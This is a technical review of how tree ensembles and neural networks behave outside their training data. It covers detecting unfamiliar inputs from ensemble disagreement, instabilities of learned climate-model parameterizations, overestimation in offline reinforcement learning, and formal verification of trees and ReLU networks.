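Trees can give the same prediction far from the data simply because they share the same outer leaves. For example, the identical trees of a forest without bagging always give the same predictions on the spring table. In the bagged forest, the standard deviation of the trees' predictions is about 2.4 millimetres at a weight of 10 and exactly the same at 20 and 1,000. If the spring has no stop, the forest's error grows from about 1.5 millimetres at 10 to 31.5 at 20, but the standard deviation does not reflect this increase.

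Unseen combinations of feature values are easier to detect from disagreement among models, because trees that split on different features can put the same input in very different leaves. Malinin and colleagues tested this with two categorical features of nine values each. They left out a heart-shaped group of combinations and generated 1,000 examples of each of the others. Disagreement among ten boosted models perfectly separated the missing combinations from the familiar ones. On a second task with continuous features, the models' thresholds differed slightly near the boundaries between classes, so the models also disagreed there and some familiar inputs looked unfamiliar.

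The next test used 18 real datasets. For most of them, the unfamiliar inputs were rows from a dataset about songs, with the numbers placed in the columns of the original table and the categories chosen at random. A detection score of 1 means that every unfamiliar row has a higher uncertainty than every familiar one, and random guessing would score 0.5. Disagreement among ten independently trained boosted models scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on the eight classification datasets. On the ten regression datasets it scored between 0.45 and 1.00, and was worse than guessing on one of them.

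Malinin and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, treating ten partial sums of one boosted model as separate models. These models share most of their trees, and their disagreement was almost always a weaker signal that an input was unfamiliar.

*Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference* (2022) changes the boosting procedure so that the resulting models resemble samples from a Gaussian process. It reports that the variance among these models grew outside the training data and detected unfamiliar inputs significantly better than earlier boosted ensembles did. However, if each model is a finite sum of trees, the variance must stop growing once the input passes the last split threshold.

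The trees in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* switch to a Gaussian process for inputs away from the centre of a leaf's training examples. Their variance grows only for those inputs, so it can stay low in a gap in the middle of the examples. If a leaf's examples have weights from 1 to 4 and from 7 to 10, the centre is 5.5, and an input with that weight would count as the most familiar even though the leaf has no examples between 4 and 7.

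### Trees and networks compared directly

Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, tested ensembles of boosted trees and of neural networks on 23 tabular datasets with ordered classes, such as quality ratings for wine. They also used rows from the song dataset as unfamiliar inputs. Averaged over the datasets, the detection scores based on entropy were:

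| Signal | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average uncertainty of the individual models | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Disagreement among the models | 0.72 | 0.74 |

A score of 0.06 means the individual networks were nearly always more certain about a row of song data than about a familiar row. We would expect this from the theorem of Hein and colleagues for inputs far outside the training range. Many of the song values probably were that far outside, because Haas and Hüllermeier rescaled them using the averages and spreads of the original table. The individual trees gave a weak signal because some unfamiliar rows landed in leaves with mixed classes.

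On average, disagreement worked about equally well for both families, but they did well on different datasets. The networks scored higher on 13 datasets and the trees on 10. On a thyroid disease dataset, the trees scored 0.95 and the networks 0.17, while on a breast cancer dataset, the networks scored 0.88 and the trees 0.38. The trees' disagreement was worse than guessing on three datasets and the networks' on five.

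Rows about songs are also easier to detect as unfamiliar than the unfamiliar inputs a deployed system is likely to receive. For example, a patient with an unusual combination of ordinary test results differs much less from the training data. Neither set of tests on real datasets measured how well disagreement detects such cases.

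## What happens when predictions change the next input?

When a model's predictions change its own next inputs, a small error can push the system towards inputs absent from the training data. In such a closed loop, the model that scores better on held-out data may be the one that fails. Climate modellers have documented this with forests and neural networks. In reinforcement learning, a related problem begins during training.

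### How a small error grows

Suppose a simulation tracks how far a room's temperature is from normal. At each step, the known physics reduces a deviation of x degrees to 0.9x, and a learned component adds the effect of everything else. It should add 0.05x, so that deviations shrink by 5 percent per step. A network and a finely split forest, both trained on deviations from −1 to 1, have instead learned to add 0.15x, an error of at most 0.1 degrees in that range. Above 1, the network keeps adding 0.15x, while the forest adds a constant 0.15.

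Starting from a deviation of 0.1 degrees, the simulation develops like this:

| Step | Correct deviation | With the network | With the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 13.2 | 1.50 |
| 200 | 0.000 | 1,729 | 1.50 |

Both models drive the room out of the training range. With the network, the deviation then grows by 5% at every step without limit. The forest's run settles at an incorrect 1.5 degrees, where the physics removes exactly the 0.15 that the forest adds.

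The forest's run stays bounded only because the known physics is damped. If at each step the physics shrinks every deviation to at most r times its size, with r below 1, and the learned part adds at most M, the deviation cannot stay above M/(1 − r) in the long run. Here that limit is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5.

Suppose instead that the physics enlarges a deviation x to 1.02x at each step, and the learned part must subtract 0.07x to shrink it. Even if both models learn this perfectly between −1 and 1, the forest never subtracts more than 0.07. If a disturbance pushes the room 4 degrees from normal, the deviation is 4.01 at the next step and keeps growing. The network keeps subtracting 0.07x outside the training range, so the room returns to normal. A bounded output can therefore let deviations keep growing when the system depends on the learned part for stability.

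### Climate models with a learned component

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns, often 100 kilometres or more wide, and calculates how temperature, humidity and wind change in each column over short time steps. Thunderstorms are too small for this grid, so modellers add a parameterization, a formula that estimates how storms heat and moisten each column. A learned parameterization replaces this formula with a forest or a network. Modellers train it on a much finer simulation that resolves the storms, or on the output of a conventional formula.

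During training, every input comes from the reference simulation, regardless of what the model predicted for the previous one. In the coupled climate model, each prediction changes the column, winds carry the change to other columns, and the changed columns become the next inputs. Rasp (2019), in *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases*, writes that the model then creates its own climate, which probably lies somewhat outside the training data.

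In the first coupled tests, around 2018, forests were more robust than neural networks. O'Gorman and Dwyer ran their forest for 1,600 simulated days without numerical instability, and average temperatures across latitudes and heights had a typical error of 0.3 degrees. Their test was fairly easy, since the simulated planet had no land, ice or seasons and the forest was trained to imitate a conventional formula. Rasp reports that he and his colleagues also got a network to run stably, but that small changes to its training data or inputs quickly made simulations blow up, with increasingly unrealistic predictions in individual columns of the atmosphere.

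Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, looked for the cause of such failures. One of their networks crashed every simulation within 2 to 15 days. They approximated each network's response to small changes as linear, combined it with simplified equations for atmospheric waves, and calculated which waves would grow. Simulations crashed when a network supported growing waves that travelled faster than 5 metres per second, but not when the growing waves stayed in one place.

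They also describe an earlier network that may have confused cause and effect. Humidity in the upper atmosphere is correlated with rain, probably because storms carry moisture upwards. A network that has learned this correlation can respond to extra humidity by predicting more rain, as if the humidity had caused the storm. An ordinary test cannot expose the mistake, because the correlation holds in the test data too. In the coupled model, the mistake affects the simulation because the network's predictions change its next inputs. Removing the upper atmospheric levels from the inputs eliminated that instability.

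### A forest and a network trained on the same data

These early studies used different training data, so they could not show whether the forests themselves made the difference. Brenowitz, Henn and colleagues (*Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics*, 2020) trained a forest and a neural network on the same simulation, with 3-kilometre resolution and realistic land and mountains. The forest had 13 trees, and the ReLU network had two layers of 128 units. Both learned from 130 snapshots of the atmosphere in August, each with 13,824 columns, and the test used 72 snapshots from the first week of September.

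On the September snapshots, the network had a higher R² than the forest at every height, although its global average was more biased. The researchers then coupled each model to a climate model with a 200-kilometre grid and started a 10-day forecast from 5 August. The simulation with the network crashed after about seven days. The simulation with the forest completed the run, but its atmosphere eventually began to dry out.

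The forecast covered dates within the training period, so the starting weather was similar to both models' training data. Any inputs unlike that data came from feeding the models' predictions back into them.

Before it crashed, the network gave the best forecasts of the three simulations for the height of the 500-millibar pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather. The forest was best for the total water in the air for the first few days. Both learned models had lower forecast errors than the conventional formulas for up to five days, but both drifted more.

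Brenowitz and colleagues say the forest is robust because it averages training targets. That fits the room example, but comparing one forest with one network on one forecast cannot rule out other causes, such as this particular network's design or training.

### A stable network

*Use of neural networks for stable, accurate and physically consistent parameterization* (Yuval, O'Gorman and Hill, 2020) tested whether networks could be stable if researchers prepared the data differently. It started from a forest that already worked. *Stable machine-learning parameterization of subgrid processes for climate modeling* (Yuval and O'Gorman, 2020) had trained that forest on a high-resolution simulation of an ocean-covered planet and run it for 1,000 days. The forest reproduced the simulation's two tropical rain bands, whereas the coarse model alone produced a single, much stronger band.

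The new network learned from the same simulation output, processed in the same way. Earlier networks had often predicted the combined effect of several processes, estimated from changes over three hours. Yuval and colleagues calculated each process separately from the state of the atmosphere at one moment. Where possible, the network predicted flows of energy and water between levels instead of net gains and losses at each level. Whatever leaves one level enters another, so these flows conserve energy and water automatically.

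All coupled simulations with this network were stable over 600 days, at two grid sizes and with several network sizes. Even a much less accurate network with one hidden layer stayed stable, though it got the rainfall wrong. The main network was more accurate than the forest on every variable in standalone tests, and about as good in the coupled model. It matched the frequency of most rainfall rates better, while the forest did better on extreme rain, average moisture and winds. The forest needed about 1,900 times as much memory as the network.

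Yuval and colleagues conclude that careful data processing may explain much of the stability that others had credited to forests. In coupled tests, however, their simulation became unstable when the network received temperature and humidity at all 48 levels, so they removed the stratospheric levels from its inputs.

The forest in this comparison, a variant of the original that did not track falling rain and snow, had needed a similar fix. Yuval and O'Gorman had to set some of its outputs to zero above 11.8 kilometres to stop a harmful feedback. Predicting averages of training targets had not been enough to prevent it.

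The forest experiments also show that standalone accuracy is a poor predictor of coupled accuracy. As Yuval and O'Gorman made the grid coarser, the forest's R² on held-out data rose but the coupled simulation got worse. Averaging over larger grid boxes smooths out random variation, which makes the targets easier to predict, but it also leaves more of the atmosphere's behaviour for the forest to represent. When the researchers compared fine-grid and coarse-grid predictions at the same scale, the fine-grid forest had smaller absolute errors, consistent with its better coupled runs.

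### Switching the network off

Engineers can also let a novelty detector decide when to use the learned component. Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, kept the conventional physics and trained a network to correct its errors. A column x then changes at the rate

physics(x) + η(x) · correction(x),

where η is 1 if the detector judges the column familiar and 0 if not. On unfamiliar columns, the conventional physics works alone.

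The simplest detector records the lowest and highest training temperature at each of 79 heights and accepts any column whose temperatures all fall within those ranges. This bounding box checks each height separately, so it cannot detect an unseen combination of in-range temperatures. It would accept a column that alternates between the hottest and coldest recorded temperature at successive heights, though no real atmosphere looks like that.

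The other detector was a one-class support vector machine, which compares a column with selected training columns x₁, x₂ and so on. Its score is

α₁·e^(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + α₂·e^(−γ‖x − x₂‖²) + …,

where the weights α come from training and γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The detector rejects a column whose score is below the lowest score of any training column.

Sanford and colleagues ran each version for a simulated year and compared its averages with those of the fine-grid simulation that had supplied the training targets. Some networks corrected only temperature and humidity, and others also corrected winds.

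| Simulation | Columns left to the physics alone | Temperature error (K) | Rainfall error (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional physics | 100% | 2.09 | 1.78 |
| Network without winds | 0% | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| Network with winds | 0% | 2.43 (crashed after 38 days) | 3.39 |
| With winds, bounding box | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 |
| With winds, support vector machine on temperature | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 |
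| With winds, support vector machine on temperature and humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 |

The bounding box prevented the crash but left errors far larger than those of the conventional physics. Both support vector machines beat the conventional physics on temperature, rainfall and total water in the air. They did so by rejecting many of the atmosphere's columns as unfamiliar, half of them even in the best run.

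The crash began in the upper air over the tropics. The network first made the air columns there slightly too warm. They were already among the hottest on the planet, so this small error was probably enough to take them beyond the training data. Their temperatures later rose out of control. The bounding box switched the network off in these columns before the final spike, but by then they had already warmed, and they stayed too warm. The support vector machine in the table reacted early enough to prevent the warming. Another one, with a smaller γ that made it count more distant inputs as similar, prevented the crash but not the warming.

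Adding a detector did not help the version of the network without winds, which was already stable. The detector rejected only 2.5 percent of columns but made temperature and rainfall slightly less accurate. The method also needs a reliable fallback for the rejected columns, which in this simulation was the conventional physics.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Networks now run stably for much longer and in more realistic climate models. Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, trained a network on data from one climate model and ran it in another for 20 simulated years. They added random noise to the inputs during training, which exposed the network to slightly wrong states like those its own errors would create. With this noise, the simulations were stable whether the network was used alone or with a conventional formula.

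In the combined version, the network also predicts its own error. The climate model uses

λ · network + (1 − λ) · conventional formula,

and lowers λ when the predicted error is high. This is easier to set up than a separate detector. But the network learns to predict its error from the same training data, so that prediction can itself fail on unfamiliar inputs. Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that the detector of Sanford and colleagues might be more reliable there.

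*From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports stable ten-year runs of a climate model with a neural network for cloud microphysics, the formation and growth of droplets, ice and snow. The training data covered the whole globe but only 12 days in January. An earlier version of the network had an R² above 0.74 in standalone tests, but the researchers had to change the data and the training before the climate model would run stably with it. They prevented negative amounts of water and excessively large changes, and added examples of extreme rates. Too many of these examples made the network predict extremes too often, which destabilised the simulation again.

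The resulting climate was about as realistic as with the conventional formula, and its long-term average errors were no smaller. A stable simulation can still be inaccurate, as was the random forest simulation that dried out in 2020. The crashes of the early networks are no longer a good guide to how a carefully built network will behave, but much of the work of building one carefully is repeated testing of the coupled system.

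### A warmer climate

A stable simulation can still get a new climate wrong. O'Gorman and Dwyer simulated a control climate with an average surface temperature of 288 kelvins and a warm one at 295. A forest trained only on the control climate predicted changes in tropical and subtropical rainfall that were wrong and much too large. When tested on columns from the warm climate, it had no skill within about 25 degrees of the equator, where temperatures exceeded anything in its training data.

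A forest trained only on the warm climate captured the change well. Places far from the equator in the warm climate resemble the tropics of the control climate, so the training data contained suitable examples for both climates. The researchers checked this explanation by training a forest only on warm-climate columns more than 25 degrees from the equator. It failed in the warm tropics but predicted the control tropics well.

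Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, found the same asymmetry with neural networks trained to reproduce a conventional convection formula. The network trained on the present climate ran stably for five years in a climate with sea surfaces 4 degrees warmer, but its rainfall error rose from 0.651 to 0.976 millimetres per day. A network trained on the warmer climate worked well in both.

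Replacing the amount of water in the air with relative humidity reduced the error. Relative humidity is the amount of water as a share of the most the air can hold at its temperature. Air at 30 degrees Celsius and 80 percent relative humidity contains about 24 grams of water per cubic metre, and air at 34 degrees and the same relative humidity contains about 30. If 24 was the highest amount in training, 30 is outside the training range, but the relative humidity is still 80 percent, which is inside it. With this input, the rainfall error in the warmer climate was 0.845, and the error in outgoing heat radiation fell from 4.98 to 3.72 watts per square metre. However, errors in reflected sunlight increased, and the temperature inputs still went beyond their training range.

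*Climate-invariant machine learning* (Beucler and colleagues, 2024) proposed such inputs. *CERA* (2025) uses a version of them, relative humidity and a measure of buoyancy, as the baseline for testing its own method in a climate 4 degrees warmer.

Germain and colleagues' network lost less accuracy in the warmer climate than O'Gorman and Dwyer's forest. This does not show that networks extrapolate better, because the forest was tested on a larger warming and its training climate had no seasons to widen the range of examples. In both studies, accuracy depended on whether the training data contained atmospheric columns like those in the new climate.

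Rasp proposed collecting such examples from the loop. A high-resolution simulation runs beside the coupled model, and small adjustments keep it close to the state the network has produced. The simulation's response provides the correct target for that state, and the network continues training on these targets. He demonstrated the method only on a toy model of the atmosphere with a single input per prediction. In a full climate model, the method would require running the computationally demanding simulation throughout this training.

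### When predictions become training targets

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn high rewards over time. The agent's actions determine which states it encounters next, so any agent in use is part of a closed loop. Many methods add a second loop by using the model's predictions as its next training targets.

Fitted Q-iteration is a simple example. It starts from records of a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The goal is to learn Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1 (unrelated to the detector's γ). Each round computes a target for every record,

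r + γ · (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′),

using the current model, then trains a new model on these targets.

This procedure can diverge even on a tiny problem with no noise. In a well-known example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The true values are therefore zero. Suppose a linear model predicts w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. Both targets are γ · 2w, and the least-squares fit to them gives

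new w = (6/5) · γ · w.

With γ = 0.9, each round multiplies w by 1.08, so an initial error of 1 grows to about 2,200 after 100 rounds. The model can represent the correct answer exactly, with w = 0, but repeated fitting moves w further from it.

Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved that this cannot happen with methods he called averagers. An averager predicts a weighted average of the targets, with non-negative weights that sum to at most one and do not depend on the targets. His proof concerns value iteration, which repeats the same kind of update. For fitted Q-iteration the argument runs as follows:

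1. Take two versions of the model whose predictions differ by at most δ anywhere.
2. Their largest values at any next state also differ by at most δ, so their targets differ by at most γδ.
3. Both versions average their targets with the same weights, and an average of differences no larger than γδ is itself no larger than γδ.

Each round therefore multiplies the difference between any two versions by γ, so they all converge to the same solution. With γ = 0.9, a difference of 10 falls below 0.01 after 66 rounds.

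Boosted trees are not averagers, even with their structure held fixed, because they can give some training targets negative weights. In the earlier three-point example, the weights at the unseen combination were −1, 1 and 1. If each target changes by up to δ in either direction, the prediction there can change by up to 3δ. A discount of 0.9 reduces this to 2.7δ, which is still larger than the change in any single target.

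### Why refitting the trees breaks the proof

A forest's weights are non-negative and sum to one, but an ordinary forest's splits depend on the targets. Changing the targets can therefore change the weights, so step 3 no longer holds.

A tree with one split shows how large the effect can be. Let the inputs be (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1).

| Targets at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | Best split | Prediction at (1,0) |
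|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 9.9 | First feature | 10 |
| 0, 9.9, 10 | Second feature | 4.95 |

No target changed by more than 0.1, but the prediction at (1,0) changed by 5.05 because that example now shares a leaf with (0,0). With fixed weights, the prediction could have changed by at most 0.1.

Refitted forests still cannot diverge to infinity. If no reward exceeds R in size and the first predictions lie within ±R/(1 − γ), all later targets and predictions stay in that range. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the range is −10 to 10. The values may keep fluctuating within it from round to round.

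Engineers can restore the convergence proof by fixing the trees' structure after some number of rounds and then updating only the leaf values. They can also choose the splits at random, without looking at the targets, and reuse them in every round. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) discuss both options in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*. Convergence means that further rounds no longer change the values, but the values may still be wrong.

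### Untried actions look too good

Taking the largest predicted value favours actions whose values the model overestimates. Suppose ten actions are all worth zero, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is about 1.5 on average, and the next training targets are computed from it.

An agent that can act will try the overrated action, receive a low reward and correct its estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of records. If none of them includes the action, nothing corrects the error, and later rounds of training spread it to the estimates for earlier states.

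A model's predictions outside its training data affect which actions an agent chooses. Suppose an engineer has run a motor at power levels from 1 to 5, with a reward equal to the power level, and level 10 would burn the motor out. A neural network that extends the linear trend predicts a reward of 10 at level 10, so an agent that maximizes predicted reward would prefer that level to every level tested. A tree predicts a reward of 5 at both level 5 and level 10, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

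Ernst and colleagues tested fitted Q-iteration with several kinds of tree on control problems that included driving a car up a hill and balancing a bicycle. Ensembles generally learned better policies than single trees. This showed that forests can work in practice without the convergence guarantee, but the researchers did not set out to compare forests with neural networks.

Networks can fail badly in the offline setting. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) trained two network agents at the same time on the same experience from a simulated robot, but only one agent chose the robot's actions. The other performed much worse, and the researchers traced this to unrealistic value estimates for actions that the recorded experience did not cover.

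*Solving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Decision Tree Regression* (Koirala and Fleming, 2024) reports that boosted trees performed at least as well as established methods on standard robot tasks and usually trained within minutes. But these trees predict which action to take directly from the records and never estimate the value of an untried action, so the result cannot show whether trees overestimate such values less than networks do.

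Fujimoto and colleagues addressed this by restricting the agent to actions similar to those recorded in similar states. This works much like the detector in the climate model, with the recorded behaviour as the fallback. It also limits how far the agent can improve on that behaviour, because it excludes better actions that nobody tried along with the dangerous ones.

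## What can be guaranteed for inputs nobody has tested?

Engineers can prove limits on what a trained model will output for every input in a region, whether or not the training data covered that region. This works for both tree ensembles and ReLU networks, although finding a proof can take too long for large models of either kind. A proof only rules out bad predictions if someone can state in advance which outputs would be bad.

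### Proofs about a whole region

Formal verification covers a whole region of inputs at once, whereas testing always leaves some inputs unchecked. The engineer specifies the region and a property the outputs must have there, such as "for every weight from 10 to 100, the predicted stretch is at least 30 millimetres". As *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) explains, a program then tries to prove the property or to find a counterexample, a single input that violates it.

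The program needs only the model's thresholds or weights, not the training data, so being far outside the training range does not by itself make a region harder to verify.

### Finding the maximum of a boosted model

Suppose a boosted model is the sum of two trees. Tree A gives 1 if x is at most 5 and 4 otherwise. Tree B gives 2 if x is at most 3 and −1 otherwise. The output can never exceed 4 + 2 = 6, the sum of the trees' largest leaves. But no input reaches both of those leaves, because tree A gives 4 only when x is above 5 and tree B gives 2 only when x is at most 3.

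| Input | Tree A | Tree B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x at most 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x above 3, at most 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| x above 5 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The true maximum is 3, so the model meets a requirement that its output never exceed 5, but the bound of 6 is too loose to prove this.

The quick bound takes little time because the program visits each leaf only once. The tool described in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* tries this bound first and runs an exact search only if the bound is too loose. The exact search goes through the trees one at a time, tracks the box of inputs that reaches all the leaves chosen so far, and drops any combination of leaves whose box is empty.

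Twenty trees with five levels of splits have 32 leaves each, which makes 32²⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of leaves. If all the trees split on the same single feature, they have at most 620 thresholds together, so at most 621 combinations are possible and a program can check every one. If each tree splits on a different feature, every combination is possible, but the quick bound is exact. The hard cases are those where trees share some features but not others.

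*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) describes a search that tries the most promising combinations of leaves first. For each partial combination, the program adds the values of the leaves chosen so far to the largest compatible leaf value in each remaining tree. In the example, if the program chooses the leaf worth 4 in tree A, the largest compatible value in tree B is −1, for a total of 3. If it chooses the leaf worth 1, the largest compatible value is 2, also for a total of 3. This single step lowers the bound from 6 to the true maximum of 3.

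No known method quickly finds the maximum output of every tree ensemble, because the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether a list of conditions, each on three yes-or-no variables, can all be true together. A tree with three levels can output 1 when one of these conditions is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum of 100 such trees, one for each condition, can reach 100 only if all 100 conditions can be true together. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses similar subtrees to prove that a related problem is hard even for trees of depth 4.

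Many practical cases are still manageable. Devos and colleagues tested ensembles of 25 to 500 trees with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. When their program runs out of time, it reports an upper bound on the maximum output and usually an input whose output is close to that maximum. On three of the four datasets, the gap between the bound and that input's output was at most half the bound in more than 95 percent of cases. Chandra and colleagues usually completed their searches within about an hour and a half on models of up to 1,000 trees.

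### Bounding a ReLU network

Bounds for networks can be loose for the same reason. Take a network with two units,

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

and inputs from −1 to 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the separate limits gives a bound of 2. The two units are never on at the same time, however, and the true maximum is 1.

Splitting the region at zero removes the slack. Below zero the first unit is off, above zero the second is off, and the bound is 1 on both sides. In this method, called branch and bound, a program splits the region or fixes whether a unit is on, computes a bound for each part, and keeps splitting the parts whose bounds are still too loose. Fifty undecided units could produce as many as 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵.

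Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never exceeds the straight line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives an upper bound of exactly 1 on the sum of the two functions, without any splitting. Linear bound propagation carries lines like these through all the layers of a network.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound. One of the competition's benchmarks encodes 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, so the general verification problem is as hard for networks as for trees.

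The networks in the competition varied in size. The smallest well-known ones have 300 units and five inputs, and advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Early attempts to verify them took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds. Its largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, and its verification tasks range from allowing changes to one pixel to allowing slight changes to all 150,528 input values.

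A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to what a tool can prove about it, because difficulty also depends on the region of inputs and on how the network was trained. On six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled about 95 percent of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each. Each task covered only tiny changes to one image.

Verification programs can also have bugs. In the competition's main track, the organisers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from an early prototype. Rounding can also invalidate a proof, since many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds every number. The tree tool in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* avoids this problem by using the same 32-bit arithmetic as the software that trained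 the model.

### Sensitivity to small changes

A tree's output can jump. In the example above, tree A gives 1 at x = 5 and 4 at 5.0001. A ReLU network is continuous, so a small enough change in the input always produces a small change in the output. But the slope can be very steep. The network

1 + max(0, 1000(x − 5)) − max(0, 1000(x − 5.003))

also gives 1 at x = 5, and it reaches 4 at 5.003. For a sensor that reads to two decimal places, it behaves just like the tree. Continuity also does not prevent a sudden change of class, because any classifier that uses more than one class has inputs on either side of a boundary that are almost identical.

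A classifier is robust at an example if no change to the input within a stated limit alters the predicted class. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* measured robustness for models that predict whether two vehicles will collide. For ensembles of 25 trees, the table gives the share of 3,000 test examples on which the model was provably correct for every change within a 5 percent margin.

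| Model | Accuracy | Provably robust | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, depth 10 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 286 s |
| Random forest, depth 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 2,520 s |
| Boosted trees, depth 5 | 93.8% | 40.4% | 2 s |
| Boosted trees, depth 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 511 s |

Within each family, the deeper trees were more accurate but less robust. Adding noisy copies of the examples to the training data raised the robustness of the depth-10 forest to 60.0 percent and lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 points. It also slowed verification, which took almost 15 hours for the depth-20 forest.

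Ladner and colleagues report comparable figures for networks that classify small photographs, where every colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its range. One network had an accuracy of 83.5 percent and was provably correct under all such changes for 66.0 percent of images. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4 percent, but was provably correct for only 60.3 percent. The wider network may not be less robust, though, because the tool ran out of time on 14.3 percent of its images, compared with 6.6 percent for the narrower one. The true share could therefore be from 60.3 to 74.6 percent for the wider network and from 66.0 to 72.6 percent for the narrower one.

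These results do not show which family is more robust, because the tasks and the permitted changes differed. Tabular networks would be a fairer comparison with trees. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) tested more than 200 of them, but it used simulated attacks, which can fail even when a harmful change exists.

### Searching beyond the test examples

Robustness tests of this kind cover only small regions around known examples, so they provide no guarantee for inputs far from all of them. Sensitivity is a stricter property that covers the entire input space. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) call a model sensitive to a feature if, somewhere in that space, changing only that feature by no more than a set amount clearly changes the output. Their program estimates how many of the regions formed by the trees' thresholds contain an input where this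 happens, with an error bound that holds with high probability. They tested it on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees.

Some jumps are legitimate, as when a university that admits students above a certain grade treats two nearly equal applicants differently. Chandra and colleagues therefore look for glitches, where the output moves one way and then back again as one feature rises slightly. The two-tree model has a dip of this kind, from 3 to 0 and back to 3. If tree B's threshold were 4.99 instead of 3, the dip would be only 0.01 wide, and ordinary test data would probably include no points in it.

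Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every model they examined. In a breast cancer model, the predicted chance of malignancy dropped sharply and then rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. The researchers suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but they have not tested this.

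### Monotonicity constraints

Requiring a model to be monotonic in a feature guarantees that raising that feature, with the others fixed, can only move the output in one direction, if at all, even for inputs nobody has tested. Lenders use such constraints for fairness in credit scoring, according to *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022). For example, a lender may want to be sure that an additional missed payment never improves an applicant's score.

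With one-split trees, a boosting program can enforce this by rejecting any split that gives the higher side a lower value. It would accept tree A but not tree B. Since no accepted tree's output falls as the input rises, their sum doesn't fall either. Deeper trees need further checks between branches.

For networks, *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes replacing each weight with its square, so that no weight can be negative. If such a network uses ReLU units, the slope of its output can never decrease as the input grows. It could not learn that a spring levels off when it hits a stop, even from examples beyond the stop. Units whose own output levels off, such as tanh, avoid this restriction.

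Developers can also leave the weights unconstrained and verify that the trained network is monotonic. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) penalises violations during training, verifies the network, and increases the penalty until the network passes. Verification is necessary because, as *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) points out, a penalty alone does not guarantee monotonicity on new inputs.

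Monotonicity also makes other proofs easier. If a model never decreases in any feature, its maximum over a box is at the corner where every feature has its highest value. One prediction at that corner gives the maximum without a search, for both trees and networks.

### Decision trees extracted from networks

A single decision tree is much easier to check than an ensemble or a network, because each leaf can be examined separately. But good trees are hard to train for control tasks. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) reports that an existing method for learning tree policies failed even at balancing a pole on a cart. Its method therefore trains a network first, then trains a tree on states labeled with the actions the network would choose. The resulting trees earned perfect rewards on the tasks tested. A general-purpose solver took only seconds to prove properties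 of a tree that played the video game Pong.

The proof applies to the tree, so engineers have to deploy the tree, not the network it imitates. An exact conversion avoids this problem. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a tree can test which piece an input belongs to and then apply that piece's formula. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converted network controllers into equivalent trees and found that verification took much less time on two control tasks. An equivalent tree extrapolates exactly as the network did, so converting a network to a tree does not make its behaviour on new inputs any safer.

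Guarantees about single decisions may not be enough for a controller. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes guarantees about one step from guarantees about many. In the unstable room described earlier, the forest's correction provably never exceeded 0.07 degrees, yet a deviation of 4 degrees kept growing.

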